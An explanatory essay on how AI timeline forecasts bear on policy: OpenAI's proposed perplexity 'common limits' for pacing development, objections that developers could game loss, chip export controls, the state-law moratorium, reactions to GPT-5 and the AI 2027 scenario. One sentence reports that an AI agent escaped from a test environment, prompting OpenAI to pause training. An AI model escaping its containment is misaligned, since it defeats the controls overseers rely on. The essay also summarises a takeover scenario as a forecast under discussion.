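A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power will find it hard to slow down alone. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. OpenAI has now proposed a way for developers to slow down together. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

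To calculate perplexity, a developer shows a model text that it hasn't seen in training, divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N].

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss.

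The proposal includes an undated capability forecast. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be. In natural logarithms, that range corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about a half. Like an if-then commitment, a limit at that level would suit people who expect those capabilities at very different times. Developers can predict a model's loss from smaller training runs, so they could tell before a large run whether it was likely to cross the limit.

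Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

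A limit on pretraining loss alone can miss differences in capability between models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Rivals can coordinate on a measure only if a given score means the same thing at each company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the second model's perplexity is only 2. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to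 adjust for, and they are right. For example, companies could measure loss per character on a shared set of texts.

A better score also has to mean a more capable model, at least roughly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity, where lower is better, doesn't always favour the more accurate model. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 55% to the right answer on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right and has a perplexity of 1.82. A model that assigns 99% to the right answer on nine of the questions and 10% on the tenth gets one wrong, but has a perplexity of 1.27.

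Cheating is harder to deal with, because a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need access to training data and code to find subtler ones. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and capabilities could then jump if someone lifted or broke it.

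Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a limited standard would slow progress somewhat and that developers could improve it later. It would at least give people something definite to argue about. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) had complained in November that nobody knew what "pacing" AI development would involve.

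A limit would also need inspections and penalties, because rivals could gain by breaking it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

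The companies have so far coordinated only on disclosure. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores helped its competitors, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in return 12 days later. Neither company has announced giving up a training run to stay within a shared limit. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, not because of a forecast.

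## Public record: timelines as arguments for and against government action

Governments mostly act on AI forecasts by making rules, which they have to defend in public. Officials, legislators and executives have therefore left a long record of arguments that cite timelines, some for government action and some against it. A different timeline would have changed a few of the decisions, but probably not most.

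### Chip controls that needed no date

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, described the forecast behind the controls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. In 2020 a team that included future founders of Anthropic had published "scaling laws", which showed that models improved predictably with more computing power. Buchanan concluded that AI would matter greatly to national security and that computing power would decide who led. He and a few colleagues brought that conviction to the White House in 2021, and they needed until the following year to get the rules through the other departments.

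Buchanan says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and officials publicly justified them by pointing first to nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the same chips. But the historian Chris Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), calls the National Security Council's belief that advanced chips would drive AI progress "the real cause". If Miller is right, this forecast, which didn't include an arrival date, mattered more to the decision than the official explanation suggested.

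The export controls would probably have gone ahead even if AGI had been expected later, but without the forecast about computing power, Buchanan's group would have had little reason to push for them so early. Buchanan was defending his own policy in hindsight, but he had already made the argument about computing power in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. He thinks the best objection was that the Commerce Department's underfunded export bureau couldn't enforce the rules, which has nothing to do with timelines.

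By March 2025 Buchanan was also discussing dates. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), the journalist Ezra Klein asked him why people who expected such a transformative technology within two or three years had so few proposals for dealing with it. Buchanan replied that expecting it soon was consistent with not having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He called chip controls a "robustly good thing" to do early because they gained time. The short timeline made him feel more urgency, but he would have supported chip controls anyway.

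### A lead in 2026 and 2027

Dario Amodei's argument for export controls on chips depends much more on the date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, and some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might use it to build even better AI and make their lead last. He accepted that smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips, but thought millions would be much harder to hide.

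*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains how a longer timeline can reverse this argument. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have time to build its own advanced chip industry, and the controls will have encouraged it to do so while costing Nvidia sales. The technology analyst Ben Thompson opposed controls on finished chips for roughly this reason. Controls could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because China would lose less from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories if it already couldn't buy their best chips.

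Suppose the controls would bring the United States a net benefit of 40 if transformative AI arrived before 2030, and a net loss of 20 if it arrived later. If p is the probability of the earlier arrival, the expected net benefit is 40p − 20(1 − p) = 60p − 20, which is positive when p is above one-third. Someone whose median date is 2035 could easily put p at 40% and support the controls. Arguing that transformative AI will probably arrive after 2030 is therefore not enough to show that the controls are a mistake.

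The controls also differ in how soon they would affect AI. A company might need six to 12 months to buy and install chips and another six to 18 months to develop a model with them, so blocking chip sales could affect AI within one to two and a half years. Blocking sales of chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect. A ban imposed in 2025 might limit Chinese chip production in the late 2020s, and Chinese AI a year or two after that. Thompson wanted to tighten the controls on machines and drop those on chips, which makes sense on a long timeline, but on Amodei's timeline new controls on machines would take effect too late to matter much.

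A year later, in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away and again called for chip controls, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. His forecast date was now about a year later than before. Keeping the same recommendation is reasonable if the controls are worthwhile for any date in the next several years, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

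Anthropic later published a policy paper arguing that democracies had to defend their lead in computing power now. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports the paper's estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On those figures, China's own chipmakers were falling further behind, so the urgency came mainly from other ways for China to get computing power, such as smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

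A short timeline can support several policies at once. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued that the United States had "potentially only three years" to act. He wanted export controls and faster military use of AI, but also diplomacy with China and, if necessary, nationalisation. The timeline explains his urgency, but someone could accept it and still reject any of these measures.

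### Why the controls loosened

The Trump administration repealed one of Biden's chip rules in May 2025. In December it said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A rule issued in January 2026 lets officials consider licences for such chips case by case. Exports to China can't exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and sellers have to check who their buyers are.

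Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". He and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or reaching a plateau. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of their article, describes their aim as a strategy that allows for several possible futures. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, they want the tightest controls the government can enforce on every part of the chip supply chain.

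In February 2026, a Brookings commentary used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. It said that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and that models were becoming commodities, so strict controls would mostly hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Of the policy recommendations in this debate, this one depends most clearly on its forecast. The forecast has since done badly. By November, METR's time horizon was doubling faster than before. The claimed plateau is therefore no longer a good reason to loosen the controls, though rapid progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, and the commentary could still be right about Chinese competition.

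It probably wasn't President Trump's reason either. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the easing followed an October 2025 summit at which Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed chip purchases. That discussion and the 25% payment suggest that trade and revenue mattered more than any view about AGI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that neither administration has "fully grappled with AI trajectories beyond current capability".

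In December 2026, Congress was considering bills to give itself more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) attributes the bills' new momentum to a national security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. One advocate estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The scandal seems to have helped the bills more in a few weeks than two years of argument about whether AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2035.

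### Ten years without state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In June Amodei opposed the provision in the *New York Times*, writing that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that nobody could say what would happen in ten. He wanted a national transparency standard instead.

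Other opponents argued against the ban without relying on a forecast. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing that it contained the ban, objected that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. State attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing their laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was worried about children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

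The length of the ban made timelines relevant even to people who expected AGI late. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, which gives a median date around 2048. The chance that it arrives during a ten-year ban is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

The figure is 14% for a five-year ban and 6% for a two-year ban. Someone who doubts short timelines could therefore accept a two-year ban but consider a ten-year ban reckless.

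A short timeline could also have been an argument for the ban. If a race with China will be decided within two years, state laws that delay American companies do more harm. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion because he gave more weight to the danger of leaving AI unregulated. Given the many separate objections and the lopsided vote, the Senate would probably have removed the ban even if everyone had expected AGI in 2045. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the dispute continued, but no longer over a ten-year ban.

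### What officials concluded from GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it less impressive than they had expected. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post in full. Sacks described these narratives as predictions of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

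Sacks was more careful in the rest of the post than in its opening line. He praised companies' progress, but warned that the situation could change and that a few companies might still come to dominate the market. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further. Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025) quotes him as saying that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

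Sacks was mainly talking about whether one company would pull away from the others. Close competition is good evidence about that, at least while it lasts, but it is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, because five companies could all reach it in the same year. Krishnan, by contrast, was talking about the date of AGI, which one disappointing model can't settle.

Suppose someone gave AGI by 2030 a 30% chance before the release. They think a model like GPT-5 had a 60% chance of appearing in August 2025 if AGI really was that close, and an 80% chance if it wasn't. Their new probability should be

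(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

To lower the probability of imminent AGI to 1%, which might count as "effectively proven wrong", GPT-5's release would have to be about 42 times as likely if AGI were further away. Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not within several years. GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend, and OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently, so it wasn't a test of how good a much larger model would be.

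Even a large change in someone's median date might not justify a new policy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a median 15 years away instead of six makes little difference to what people should do. He thinks strategy should change if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. GPT-5 could have been a reason to lower that probability somewhat, but neither official gave a probability before or after the release.

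In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz wrote that people in Washington who mainly wanted American companies to win market share were promoting the slowdown story. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the story and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent. The H200 decision four months later fits that prediction, but the summit with Xi explains it at least as well.

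Progress since August 2025, especially in software and mathematics, has contradicted the idea of a slowdown. Sacks's claims about competition and jobs have held up better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still overtaking one another in late 2026, and there has been no large effect on jobs so far. A government that had cancelled long projects because of GPT-5 would have lost more than a year of preparation, though none of this establishes that AGI was imminent in 2025.

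### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues told a story in which AI becomes better than any human programmer in early 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year. China steals the leading American model, and the rivalry makes both governments reluctant to slow down. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to regain control.

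AI 2027 was named after a year that Kokotajlo considered especially likely, but his median forecast had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. By September 2025 he was talking about 2029, and in November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In seven months, his expected wait had grown from about three years to nearly five.

Critics of short timelines took such changes as a warning sign. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 during the same year. It asks at what point a series of reasonable adjustments becomes one repeated mistake, and suggests that forecasters re-examine their basic assumptions. This criticism is fair when forecasters keep moving a date back without saying what they got wrong.

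Supporters could answer that the authors published a detailed story, graded it and changed their dates in response. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events the scenario places 32 months after publication would take 43 to 49 months, arriving between late 2028 and mid-2029. That is a real error, but a government that needs five years to prepare would be too late on either schedule. The delay matters more for two-year projects, and for the authors' credibility with people who remember only the title.

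The scenario's best-known reader in government was Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance worried that China wouldn't pause too. The scenario presented the race with China as a danger, but Vance still saw the risk of losing it as a reason not to pause. No decision he or the administration later announced seems to have depended on the scenario's date.

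### A proposed ban and a warning without a year

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress hasn't passed it. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

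The expected date of superintelligence affects the case for each part of the bill differently. People would lose very little from a ban on superintelligence before anyone could build it, so a supporter could favour the ban whether they expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2060. The pause would immediately deprive people of the benefits of many weaker systems. If superintelligence were decades away, they would get little extra safety in return, unless the pause also protected them from dangers those systems already posed. Much the same is true of the ban on precursors, though how much people would lose depends on how many current products it covers.

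On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, though he did not name a year. He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

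Burnham wants an agreement because of the danger he warns about, but he wants it in 2027 because Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year, whenever the tipping point is expected. A very short timeline would be a problem for his plan, because AI might pass the tipping point while diplomats were still negotiating. He has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. If he thought the tipping point was only months away, it would make more sense to prepare both at once.

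### Do forecasts affect policy at all?

In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argued in May 2025 that sophisticated AI forecasts had hardly affected the strategy of the groups closest to the forecasters, those that lobby for policies on advanced AI. These groups include skilled forecasters and many policy advocates, but almost nobody whose job is to work out what a forecast means for a political campaign. Leicht didn't believe they were doing this work in secret, because it would have shown in their past campaigns.

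Leicht's examples come from 2023 and 2024. Advocates of AI safety didn't foresee countries' growing interest in AI's economic benefits, which helped turn the international safety summits away from safety. They aligned themselves closely with one party, and President Trump later repealed Biden's executive order on AI. They also relied on training-compute thresholds that were becoming less precise, which contributed to the governor's veto of California's SB 1047. And they exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility as a result.

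Most of these are failures to predict politics by people who are good at forecasting AI but didn't apply the same care to voters and governments. Even a perfect forecast of the length of tasks AI could complete wouldn't have helped anyone predict what France would do with a summit. The compute thresholds are the best example for Leicht's thesis, because advocates could have used forecasts of better training methods to anticipate the problem with them.

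Leicht thinks timing matters more in AI policy than in most other areas of policy. The technology can make a proposal obsolete before it is finished, politicians haven't yet settled on firm positions, and opportunities to pass a law don't last long. Leicht wants each organisation to bet on one course of events and prepare for it. For example, a group that expects job losses before any catastrophe should build alliances with unions now, so that people trust it on the subject when the losses come. If events go another way, the group may become irrelevant, but Leicht expects other groups to have made other bets.

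That could work for a well-funded field as a whole, provided the groups don't all choose the same fashionable forecast. It is riskier for a ministry, which can't become irrelevant and leave the job to someone else. It could also reward groups for sounding more certain than they are.

Some documents show that forecasts reached governments. The British government cited Epoch AI's research in its discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, as did the European Commission in its questions and answers about general-purpose AI and the Dutch government in its policy on generative AI. Epoch AI also advised British and European officials. Several other forecasting organisations have testified to the US Congress or answered official consultations. Most of this evidence shows that officials had access to forecasts, but much less of it shows that a forecast changed what they did. The clearest change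 of plan was at a non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which decided in 2023 that timelines were too short for its technical research to succeed in time and moved into policy and communications.

The 2022 chip controls are the best counterexample to a general version of Leicht's thesis. Buchanan's group turned a forecast about computing power into one of the most important AI policies so far, a step from forecast to policy strategy that Leicht finds missing elsewhere. Buchanan credits Sullivan and other senior White House staff with listening to the group when few people cared about AI. Leicht also accepts that linking advanced AI to national security has been a partial success.

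Vague forecasts may influence governments more than precise ones. *The AGI Mythology*, AI Now Institute's critical account of the industry, calls promised AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and says that both enthusiasts and people who fear extinction help to sustain it. People have used the claim that powerful AI is coming and China might get it first to support controls, subsidies and opposition to regulation, without having to agree on a year. Amodei gave a more sympathetic account in June 2026, writing that most policymakers were hard to persuade before AI had visible, radical effects, so advocates concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and chip controls. Such measures are designed to be worthwhile across many possible arrival dates.

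### Better evidence than a quotation

An official who has already made a decision can look for a forecast that supports it. Suppose that forecasts influenced 20 of 100 government decisions, and that officials cited a forecast in 16 of those 20. Suppose they also cited one in 48 of the other 80 because it sounded persuasive. Forecasts would then have influenced 16 of the 64 decisions with a citation, so seeing a citation would raise the probability that a forecast influenced the decision only from 20% to 25%. Searching for citations also misses decisions like the 2022 controls, where officials gave other reasons first.

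The scope of the first chip controls fits Miller's account but doesn't prove it. According to ICLE, the controls covered both a chip's computing performance and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Fast connections matter a great deal when developers train a large model on thousands of chips, but supercomputers for weapons research need them too.

Papers written before the decision would be much stronger evidence. For the H200 licences, researchers would want the options that officials put to the president, any estimate of China's AI capabilities with and without the chips, and the date by which officials expected those capabilities to matter. If an analyst calculated the chips' effect for both 2027 and 2035 and recommended different sales limits, the forecast was clearly part of the reasoning. If the papers discussed only trade and Nvidia's revenue, the forecast probably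 played no part.

Drafts written before and after a sudden change in expectations would also be useful. GPT-5 changed what many people in Washington thought about AGI within a few days, while most of the other facts about China and chips stayed the same. If officials had loosened a draft rule later that month and cited slower AI progress as the reason, that would be good evidence that expectations about AI influenced the rule. Governments usually keep such papers secret for years, and memoirs and interviews appear first. A ministry could help by publishing each rule with the timeline it assumes and what would make the ministry reconsider. In 2025, ICLE similarly advised officials working on chip controls to acknowledge their implicit forecasts and set clear measures for checking them.
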